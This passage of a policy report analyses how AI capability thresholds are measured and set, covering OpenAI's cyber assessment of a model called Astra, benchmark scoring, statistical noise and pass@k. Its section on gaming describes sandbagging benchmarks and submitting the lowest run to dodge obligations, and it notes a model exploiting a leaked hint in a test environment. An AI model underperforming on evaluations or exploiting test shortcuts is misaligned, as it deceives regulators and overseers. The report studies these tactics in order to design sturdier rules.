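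The remaining evidence came from tests by experts. In these tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI named no score that would have settled the matter and no formula for weighing the tests against the experts' findings. It hardly needed them for most of the threshold, because the criteria concern what a model can do, and one working attack on a hardened browser proves that it can do that, whatever its average success rate. The requirement of "many" critical systems is harder to meet with a single attack. The expert findings that OpenAI described in detail concern a browser and an operating system, and extending them to many critical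 systems is a judgement. That judgement may well be right, but another company could have looked at the same evidence and stopped at "cannot rule out".

In August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, without being certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. An explicit rule that treats doubt about a crossing as a crossing would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. OpenAI applied something close to such a rule in this case, but it decided for itself when the doubt was serious enough.

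### Score ranges fixed before the test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that leaves the judgement with the developer but makes it easier to check. They wrote its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a poor test, because the criteria require only that readers get enough information to notice the test's flaws.

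One criterion covers what the scores would mean. For full credit, a developer has to state which range of scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, which would "rule out" one, or both, give a reason for the ranges, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. A rule-in or rule-out range is strong if it would give high confidence by itself, and many tests can provide only one of the two. For example, if a test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that fails it almost certainly can't do the real work, but a model that passes might still be unable to.

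McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. If a model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, but a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that it has them and calls for further testing. The developer can therefore conclude either "no" or "not yet known", which often reflects what a test can establish more accurately than a single pass mark does.

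Under the standard, developers should fix the ranges before testing because this promotes impartiality. Suppose a developer runs ten attempts at a network attack. If it has already seen three successes, it can settle on a limit of 50%, and if it has seen six, it can find reasons for 70%. Each limit might be defensible on its own, but a developer that picks the limit after the test can always choose one above the result. Developers should therefore also state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party such as a government institute. They may still change their minds if something unexpected turns up, provided they acknowledge the change.

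When results vary between runs, the developer must fix which result counts as well as the range. Elsewhere in STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and scores 68.8% in its best run. With a rule-out limit of 60%, this model would pass if judged by its average but not if judged by its best run. STREAM calls for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and suggests that both the average and the maximum will usually be informative. A developer that reports both without naming the deciding one in advance can still choose between them after seeing the results.

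Astra's biology tests meet part of this standard. OpenAI published a numerical threshold for every test and explained where it came from, which is more than just saying that experts were consulted. But its account doesn't say when it set the thresholds for the new tests, and it did not state beforehand how many of the four High tests a model had to pass. The EU code doesn't close this gap, because a new signatory need not have its framework ready until two weeks before release, when the main tests may already be over.

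### The case for leaving the threshold to developers

Astra's cyber results support the argument for expert judgement. Under a statute that relied on ExploitBench, the score of 100% would have been accepted. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, saw that the model was recalling old flaws, and built a better test within weeks. Astra still received the Critical label, because the results on newer flaws and the expert assessments also supported it. A single prescribed test could have led to the same label, but it could not have shown whether Astra deserved it.

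Tests also stop being useful quickly. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, because its models had become too good at them. In biology it dropped a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the answer. The model was supposed to identify which of five candidate proteins worked without knowing how many did, but the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true", which gave away the number. A developer can replace such a test as soon as it notices the fault, which is much faster than the EU has managed with its compute figure.

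A developer that is free to replace its tests can drop those with inconvenient results. In this case OpenAI reported results from the two retired biology tests alongside the new ones, and Astra fell below the indicative thresholds on both sets, so the change did not affect the finding. A law could require developers to report both old and new results whenever they change tests. This would take little extra work and would reveal most attempts to replace a test the model fails with one it passes.

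### Objections and replies

Critics can object that "meaningful assistance" and "many hardened systems" have no agreed boundary, which makes the thresholds hard to enforce. Defenders can reply that a numerical threshold would measure test scores, when the danger lies in attacks and weapons. That reply is persuasive for a model that reliably breaks into hardened browsers. It is much less persuasive for a model that succeeds three times in ten, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it meets the threshold. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers helps only a little, because the Code lets providers express their risk estimates in labels such as "moderate" or "critical".

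SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes the problem worse in one respect, because a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A regulator can show that a company broke a promise to add safeguards when a model passes 50% on a named test, but can rarely show that it broke a promise to act on a "significant" increase in risk. The EU code discourages vagueness by requiring providers to justify their tiers to the AI Office, but this works only if the office is willing to reject vague tiers.

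The more serious objection is that developers can decide how to interpret a result after seeing it, when they also profit from the release. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. OpenAI, by contrast, chose the more burdensome label in both of its decisions when it was unsure, and in biology it scored refusals in the way that made its model look most dangerous. But two cautious decisions by one company are little evidence of what a company would do if caution cost it a year's revenue. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to register the ranges and the deciding statistic with a regulator before testing. Doing so would address much of this objection while still letting developers choose the test.

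Comparisons between firms remain difficult even when everyone acts in good faith. Refusals, for example, can be scored in at least three ways. OpenAI's basic virology score for Astra, which counts refusals as failures, is 55.8%, and its adjusted score, which counts them as successes, is 63.1%. SecureBio, the research organisation that supplied the questions, leaves refusals out and reported 57.8% for a pre-release version. All three figures are far above the 31% threshold, so the scoring method didn't affect the result. On the tacit-knowledge test, however, Astra falls short of the threshold if refusals count as failures and passes if they count as successes.

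Defenders reply that common practice will emerge. The EU code obliges signatories to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and STREAM would let outsiders see where two companies' methods differ, though it would not remove the differences. If a legislator wants the same test result to have the same legal effect for every developer, someone other than the developers has to choose the test, the scoring method and the cut-off.

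## A score fixed by the regulator and a prescribed way to measure it

A regulator can choose and publish the test, the scoring method and the cut-off. Every developer then runs the same questions under the same settings, calculates a score with the same formula and compares it with the same cut-off. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes such a rule for the EU's AI Act. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission expects the studies to inform its work under the Act, but the proposal is not Commission policy.

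The proposal supplies the required score that Article 3(64) leaves out of its definition of high-impact capabilities.

### How four benchmarks become one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. The worked example uses four benchmarks and takes its limit from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Prescribed runs | GPT-4o's score |
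|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten answer options | about 12,000 | 1 | 73.5% |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 198 | 3 | 43.9% |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 1,324 | 3 | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 3 | 90.2% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the benchmark scores into one. Suppose there were only two benchmarks, and each model were a point on a graph, with its science score on one axis and its maths score on the other. Models that are good at one are usually good at the other, so the points would form a long, sloping cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that line becomes its overall score. The same calculation works with four benchmarks.

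Hobbhahn and colleagues start from a table of 33 models' results. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by a measure of its spread, and then apply PCA. The result simplifies to one line that a developer can fill in, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

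Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores 0. GPT-4o scores 0.99, which becomes the threshold, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o only as an illustration and leave the real choice of model to the enforcement authority. They say that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

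The single score accounts for only 69% of the variation between models in the table. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to it once they are on a common scale, so Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a plain average of the four results as a simpler alternative, which they think would lose very little.

Rounding the weights can change whether a model reaches the limit. The study derived its limit of 0.99 from the results of GPT-4o, the reference model, using unrounded weights. With the rounded weights printed above, the same results give 0.98. A regulation would therefore have to print the weights in full.

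### Screening steps and prescribed settings

Developers of weak models would not have to run every benchmark. Under the proposal's illustrative figures, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out of scope. Developers of the remaining models then run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only those whose models pass both steps run the other benchmarks and calculate the overall score.

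The first step would exclude 19 of the 33 models. The text does not make clear whether a model drops out at the second step by missing one cut-off or only by missing both. Llama 3.1 405B misses only the science cut-off, and Claude 3 Opus only the maths one. Both are well under the overall limit, so here the ambiguity affects only how much testing is needed, but a statute would need to resolve it. Screening can also make errors, but only by releasing a model that should have been tested further.

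For all four benchmarks, the proposal prescribes a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities for the next token unchanged. The model gets no worked examples and reasons step by step before answering. The MMLU-Pro score comes from a single run, and each of the other three is the average of three runs.

The list does not set a maximum answer length, and such a limit caused an error in the study's own table. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer and came 31st of 33 with a score of −2.66. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth with 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the error and describe the table as a proof of concept. They also suggest that the regulator could supply the tests as ready-made software, which would let it fix the answer length and any other setting that a written list might miss.

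### The noise left after three runs

The proposal prescribes repeated runs but compares the resulting score directly with the limit, without allowing for the remaining variation. The benchmark sizes give an upper bound on that variation.

If a model's true success rate on a benchmark of n questions is p, and the developer averages K independent runs, the variance of the result is at most p(1 − p)/(nK). The true variance is smaller if the model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. To obtain the variance of the overall score, one multiplies each benchmark's variance by the square of its weight and adds the four results:

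variance ≤ 2.60² × p₁(1 − p₁)/12,000 + 3.27² × p₂(1 − p₂)/594 + 2.30² × p₃(1 − p₃)/3,972 + 1.98² × p₄(1 − p₄)/492

At GPT-4o's success rates this comes to about 0.0056, so the standard deviation of the score is at most 0.075. Other success rates could give a higher bound, but never above 0.083, the value when all four rates are 50%.

Doing one percentage point better on every benchmark raises a model's overall score by about 0.10. A model whose true score is 0.10 above the limit could test below it up to 9% of the time. Mistral Large, the model just under the limit in the table, scored 0.94. If that were its true score, it could test at or above the limit up to 25% of the time.

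About four-fifths of this variance comes from GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight and only 198 questions. Running it twelve times instead of three would lower the bound on the standard deviation to about 0.047 and the 9% to about 2%. The model would have to answer only about 10% more questions, because most of the questions are in MMLU-Pro. A regulator that adopted the proposal should probably make this change, which requires no new test.

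The calculation covers only variation between runs on these questions. If the law refers to general ability, the choice of questions adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce.

### What the robustness tests measured

In an annex to the study, Hobbhahn and colleagues report how stable the ranking is when the data change. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when the order is identical.

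They first added random errors to every benchmark result. With a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97, and with 5 points it was 0.91. They then removed one benchmark at a time, which left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and two at a time, which lowered it to 0.80 in the worst case. Removing models made the least difference, and tau still averaged 0.98 with 20 of the 33 gone.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is sufficiently robust for practical purposes, but they call the analysis preliminary. Their tests support using the basket to rank models, but are weaker evidence that it classifies them reliably, because tau gives every pair of models equal weight, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so if Mistral Large and GPT-4o swapped places and nothing else moved, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral would have acquired a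 set of legal duties. A better test for a regulator would count how many models cross the limit when the data change.

### The case for one common protocol

The main attraction of this approach is that it treats developers equally. When developers define their own thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, identical model answers can have different consequences, for instance if the companies score refusals differently. A regulator that fixes the protocol decides such questions for every company before it knows which ones will benefit.

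Self-assessment also becomes simple. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. Most developers already run MMLU-Pro. A small company could therefore find out within weeks whether its model reaches the threshold, without hiring specialists to interpret words such as "meaningful assistance".

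The regulator can also repeat the measurement, and under the proposal its figure prevails if it gets substantially better results than the provider with the same methods. "Substantially" needs a number, because two honest measurements of the same model will differ. With the bound of 0.075 for each measurement, the regulator's score could be 0.2 higher by chance up to 3% of the time, even if the provider followed every instruction.

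### Existing guidance and standards on repeated runs

In writing its protocol, a regulator could draw on guidance that technical bodies are producing for running and reporting benchmarks, though most of it is voluntary or unfinished.

NIST has gone furthest, releasing a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and invited comments until 31 March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task in their own work, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead, and to warn evaluators against presenting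 a single run as proof of reliable ability.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The network recommends running several trials per question and reporting the uncertainty of every result, but it lets evaluators choose the number of trials to fit their budget. It also recommends always scoring answers by the same criteria, but warns that giving every model identical prompts may keep some from performing at their best. This is a problem for any prescribed protocol, because the same settings may not elicit every model's capabilities equally well.

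A second NIST document, AI 800-3, is already published and covers the statistics. NIST found that a common formula for confidence intervals, which divides the spread of results across questions by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide if only performance on those fixed questions matters. A regulator that asks for an interval should therefore also prescribe the formula, because otherwise two providers with identical results could report different intervals.

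International standards bodies have covered the testing of AI more broadly:

- ISO's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) includes a clause on probabilistic and non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. It is a published technical report.
- ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, applies general software-testing standards to AI.
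- Two further parts of that series are still drafts. One covers verification and the other quality assessment of systems that generate text, for which ISO lists a working-group draft at an early stage.
- ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, is open for public comment until 4 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. Its table of contents lists dozens of metrics but no clause on repeated runs.
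- CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting prEN 18229-4 on the accuracy of AI systems. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its project on that standard.

None of the public descriptions of these documents mentions a required number of runs. The European work also concerns AI systems in general. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose models until it has tested the code of practice. If EU legislators want a fixed number of runs for these models soon, they will probably have to set it themselves.

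In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". It makes sense for a hospital choosing software, which needs a test suited to its own work, but it does not help a regulator that has to treat competing developers alike.

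### Saturated benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose calling a benchmark saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models, once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was already saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. OpenAI's o3-mini, the leading model in their table, scored 97% on HumanEval.

Scores on GPQA-diamond have since approached the maximum too. OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra, more than twice GPT-4o's result. Under the proposed rule, that score alone would not make the benchmark saturated, because it is four points below 100%. But those four points represent only about eight of the 198 questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. The proposal allows for this by letting the regulator lower the ceiling, but someone then has to judge how many questions are faulty.

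How much this matters depends on where the limit is. The old basket can still show whether a model is better than GPT-4o. But the AI Act's criterion is whether a model is among the most advanced, and almost any new leading model would exceed GPT-4o's score. If the regulator raised the limit to the score of a model with 96% on GPQA-diamond, a perfect result on that benchmark would add only 0.13 to the overall score. Faulty questions could then determine which models exceeded the limit.

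Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks and revising the limit every six months. This is reasonable in principle, but the Commission has not yet changed its single compute figure, and choosing a new basket of benchmarks involves many more decisions.

### Gaming the score

A developer that wants to avoid the duties could train its model to do badly on the benchmarks, or run them in a way that limits the model's performance. A model just above the limit would only have to underperform slightly. If it were 0.10 above, missing about six more of the 198 questions in each run of GPQA-diamond would be enough.

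In reply, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical checks or whistleblowers to expose violations. They also argue that a low score damages a developer's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. This would deter a developer that had to fall far behind its competitors, but it is a weak deterrent for one that needs to lose only three points on one benchmark, especially if it can advertise a higher score obtained with different settings.

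A simpler trick is to run the whole procedure several times and submit the lowest result, which requires no change to the model and which the proposal doesn't prevent. For a model whose true score is 0.10 above the limit, five complete attempts could produce at least one score below the limit up to 38% of the time. The regulator could stop this by running the tests itself, or by requiring the provider to register the test beforehand and submit the first complete result.

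Hidden questions would make both kinds of gaming harder. They would also reduce contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions in training and so scores too high. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data that developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. But a developer can't assess its own model on questions it isn't allowed to see. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine public benchmarks for self-assessment with the option of hidden sets for checking. This seems the best compromise, provided the regulator uses the hidden sets often enough for developers to take them seriously.

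### Dangers that a general score misses

None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and general knowledge and still be dangerous in one field, perhaps because its developer trained it on specialised data. PCA makes such a model harder to notice, because it keeps what the benchmarks have in common and leaves out much of what is peculiar to one model.

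The proposal's use of a general score is defensible because Article 3(64) concerns general capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues also say that a basket should match the ability of interest, and that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. A regulator worried about network attacks could apply the same approach to a basket of cyber tasks, though it would have to keep many of the tasks secret and pay for longer tests.

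*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) recommends adding a second trigger based on safety benchmarks. Because safety tests are more expensive, developers would run them only on models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. The high-risk condition would catch some specialised models, but not one whose developer sells it for ordinary use and has overlooked what it can do. Safety benchmarks are also less mature than those for knowledge or coding, so the regulator would have more trouble justifying a fixed limit.

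Averaging would still be a problem even if the cyber tasks were well chosen. If a model breaks into a hardened network in one of three attempts, it gets a third of the credit for that task under the prescribed formula, although one success gives an attacker all the access he needs.

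## Counting a capability as present if one of many attempts succeeds

An average success rate measures how often a single attempt succeeds. An attacker who can retry gets as many attempts as he can afford, so a law aimed at misuse could base its threshold on what a model achieves within a stated number of attempts or a stated budget. The hypothetical statute on network attacks would then cover any model with a 50% or greater chance of completing the attack at least once in, say, five attempts.

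### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If a model's true success rate on a task is p and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of this value over the tasks. Testers don't know p, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed rate into the formula gives too low a result on average. Their unbiased estimator uses n attempts, where n is at least k, of which c succeed:

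estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

As before, C(n, k) is the number of groups of k attempts that can be chosen from the n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no success.

The opposite measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, because a shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. If a task is tried n times and c of those trials succeed, the estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

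AISI's result of three successes in ten attempts gives a pass@1 of 30%. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is about 92%. Of the 45 possible pairs, 3 contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2, the chance that both attempts succeed, is about 7%. The model would therefore exceed a 50% threshold on pass@5 but not on pass@1 or pass^2.

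The 92% estimate is uncertain because it comes from the same ten attempts. The confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the single-attempt rate translates into a pass@5 between 29% and over 99%. The estimate is least stable when k equals n, because it is then 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% if none did. A model with a true success rate of 6.7% would score 100% in half of ten-attempt tests and 0% in the rest. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a reasonably large n relative to k among the estimator's assumptions. OpenAI used k equal to n for each flaw when it scored Astra on ExploitBench, giving credit for a stage if any of five attempts reached it.

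On a single task, choosing k amounts to choosing a different limit for the ordinary success rate:

| Attempts (k) | Success rate at which pass@k reaches 50% | Success rate at which pass^k reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 99.93% |

A legislature that writes "50% within 100 attempts" has in effect set a limit of 0.7%.

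### Equal averages, different models

Across several tasks, pass@k also distinguishes between models with the same average success rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every task solves about 97% of the tasks within ten attempts, while one that always solves the same 30% of tasks still solves only those after ten attempts.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of success rates on three problems. The first set is 0.1%, 70% and 90%, which averages 53%, and the second is 5%, 10% and 25%, which averages 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, the expected share of problems solved at least once is 67% for the first set, because the hardest problem is still rarely solved, and 84% for the second. If the concern is an attacker with 20 attempts,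 a regulator who ranked the two by their single-attempt averages would focus on the one less likely to succeed.

A model's results can be consistent on some tasks and vary on others. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could still be capable of a task it failed six times. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail all six attempts 53% of the time, but an attacker who ran it 100 times would almost certainly get at least one success.

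Results for pass^k show the same mixture. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If its success rate had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks very reliably. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 and pass@3 on one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, so it solved each of those tasks either on all three attempts or on none.

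The number of successes on each task is therefore the useful record for a regulator. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. Extra attempts visibly help on the "sometimes" tasks, while testers need more trials on the "never" tasks before they can rule out success.

### What one success costs

The number of attempts is a poor measure of difficulty when one attempt costs a few cents and another costs $40. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, proposes measuring cost instead. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. It gives results for one leading model on two challenges. The first required exploiting a misused encryption scheme, and the second required moving between machines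 on a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success | Chance of success with $100 | Chance of success with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | 36% | 99% |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | 8% | 64% |

The last two columns apply the pass@k formula to the number of runs that each budget buys. The model succeeds more than twice as often on the network challenge as on the other, but a success there costs over four times as much. If the threshold were a 50% chance of success, the model would be below it on both challenges with a $100 budget and above it on both with $1,000. Irregular considers both amounts affordable for attackers of modest means.

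The expected cost is an average, and an unlucky attacker pays more. An attacker who spends $224 has only about a 63% chance of success on the encryption challenge, and reaching 95% would take about 175 runs, or $670. A statute could state the rule either way, but "a 50% chance within $1,000" is easier to relate to an attacker's means than "an expected cost below $1,000".

Low success rates also make the cost hard to estimate precisely. A rate of 4.16% could come from four successes in 96 runs, or from one in 24. If it was one in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could range from roughly $190 to $38,000. Irregular gives neither the counts nor an interval, and a legal rule would need both.

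The cost also depends on when testers stop a failing run. On the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs continued to a limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker who noticed this would abandon slow runs earlier and might pay much less than $965.

### Predicting large k from few attempts

The unbiased estimator can't be used when k exceeds the number of attempts at each task. If a threat involves 10,000 attempts, testers must either run that many or predict the result from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that prediction.

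Their method treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed number of successes on each task, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted curve. They also assign each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. At large k the easy tasks are all solved, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from tasks with success rates close to zero.

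Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. For harmful requests, an attempt succeeded if the model complied. They took the true values of pass@k from existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. The method used at most 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 problems, to predict pass@k for k between 100 and 10,000.

The new method's predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets. One older method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. Another consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which is the more dangerous error for a regulator. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was more than ten times lower than its competitors', so its typical error was less than a third as large. This improvement is relative, and the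 error may still be too large to decide a case near a legal limit.

A beta distribution also gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve implies that enough attempts will solve every task. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of an artificial set in which half the tasks have a success rate of 30% and the other half are impossible. The true pass@k can never exceed 50%, but with too few attempts at the impossible tasks, the method treats them as hard but solvable and predicts too high a value. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks reduces this error considerably.

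The method works better for a regulator with a hundred short tasks than for one with a few long ones. AISI's two network simulations are far too few to estimate how difficulty is distributed. On a single simulation, testers can use the simple formula, but a small error in p, the estimated success rate per attempt, becomes a large error in pass@k.

### Harms that require reliability

One objection to pass@k is that some attackers don't get another try. Irregular describes a skilled group, often backed by a state, that targets one sensitive live system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, close the route into the system, or cause a political crisis. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is of little use to this group, however cheap the attempts are. Some plans also need several successes together. If a criminal wants to disable five power stations at once and the model succeeds at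 each 30% of the time, the plan works about 0.2% of the time.

On this view, the law should set its limit on pass^k or on a high success rate. METR's measurements show how much difference that can make. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

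Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 50% figure was a record, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. A law with a threshold set at a two-hour horizon would have covered the model if it used 50% reliability, but not if it used 80%.

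These figures are now out of date. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026), and in March it described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a further update for METR in November. The gap between the two horizons still illustrates the choice legislators face.

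High reliability is also much harder to measure than occasional success. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. A model that improves on long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon, so improving a model could bring it below a legal limit based on that horizon.

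According to the same note, some tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. One example is enough to prove occasional success, as with Astra's attack on a hardened browser.

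Applying both limits to the same task won't satisfy both sides, because only one limit would have any effect. Any model that reaches 50% on pass^k (all k attempts succeed) also reaches 50% on pass@k (at least one succeeds), so a duty that starts when either limit is met is a pass@k rule, and one that requires both is a pass^k rule. The legislature has to decide, for each kind of harm, whether the attacker can retry. An attacker usually can when making cheap attacks on many poorly defended networks, and a pass^k limit would exempt models that are already useful for those attacks.

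### Choosing k from a threat model

The obvious objection to pass@k is that almost any model passes with enough attempts. A program that guesses at random on ten-option questions has an 88% chance of answering correctly at least once in 20 attempts. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that one small model's pass@k on telecoms customer-service tasks approached 100% as k, the number of attempts, grew. If regulators can choose any k, they can put almost any model above the threshold, which then no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

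The number of attempts, k, has to come from a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, with what resources and against what target. The attacker's budget sets the first limit on k, and that limit varies by task. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 262 runs of Irregular's encryption challenge but only 24 of its network challenge.

Detection may stop the attacker before his money runs out. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a probability d of a detection that ends the campaign. An attacker with unlimited money then succeeds before he is caught with probability

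p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed before being caught if defenders notice no failures. The chance falls to about 81% if they notice one failure in ten, 46% if they notice half, and 30% if they notice every one. These figures assume a single target, and an attacker who can move to another system after being caught has a better chance. Defenders' detection rates are hard to estimate, but a regulator who decides how many attempts to count without considering them is still making an assumption about them.

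Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise success. Someone breaking into a network knows when he has gained access, so nine failed attempts lose him little except money. A novice who receives ten different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may be unable to tell which it is. If he picks one at random, his chance of success is no better than with a single attempt. If he tests each in the laboratory, k is the number of tests he has the time and materials for. Yao and colleagues make a related distinction when they associate pass@k with programming, where automatic tests can identify a correct solution. The random guesser fails because he can't tell which of his 20 answers is right.

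These considerations answer the objection for attacks whose costs and success are easy to observe. They work less well for biology, where most of the cost of a failed attempt comes from laboratory work that a computer test leaves out. A rule based on pass@k would probably exaggerate the biological danger unless k was very small.

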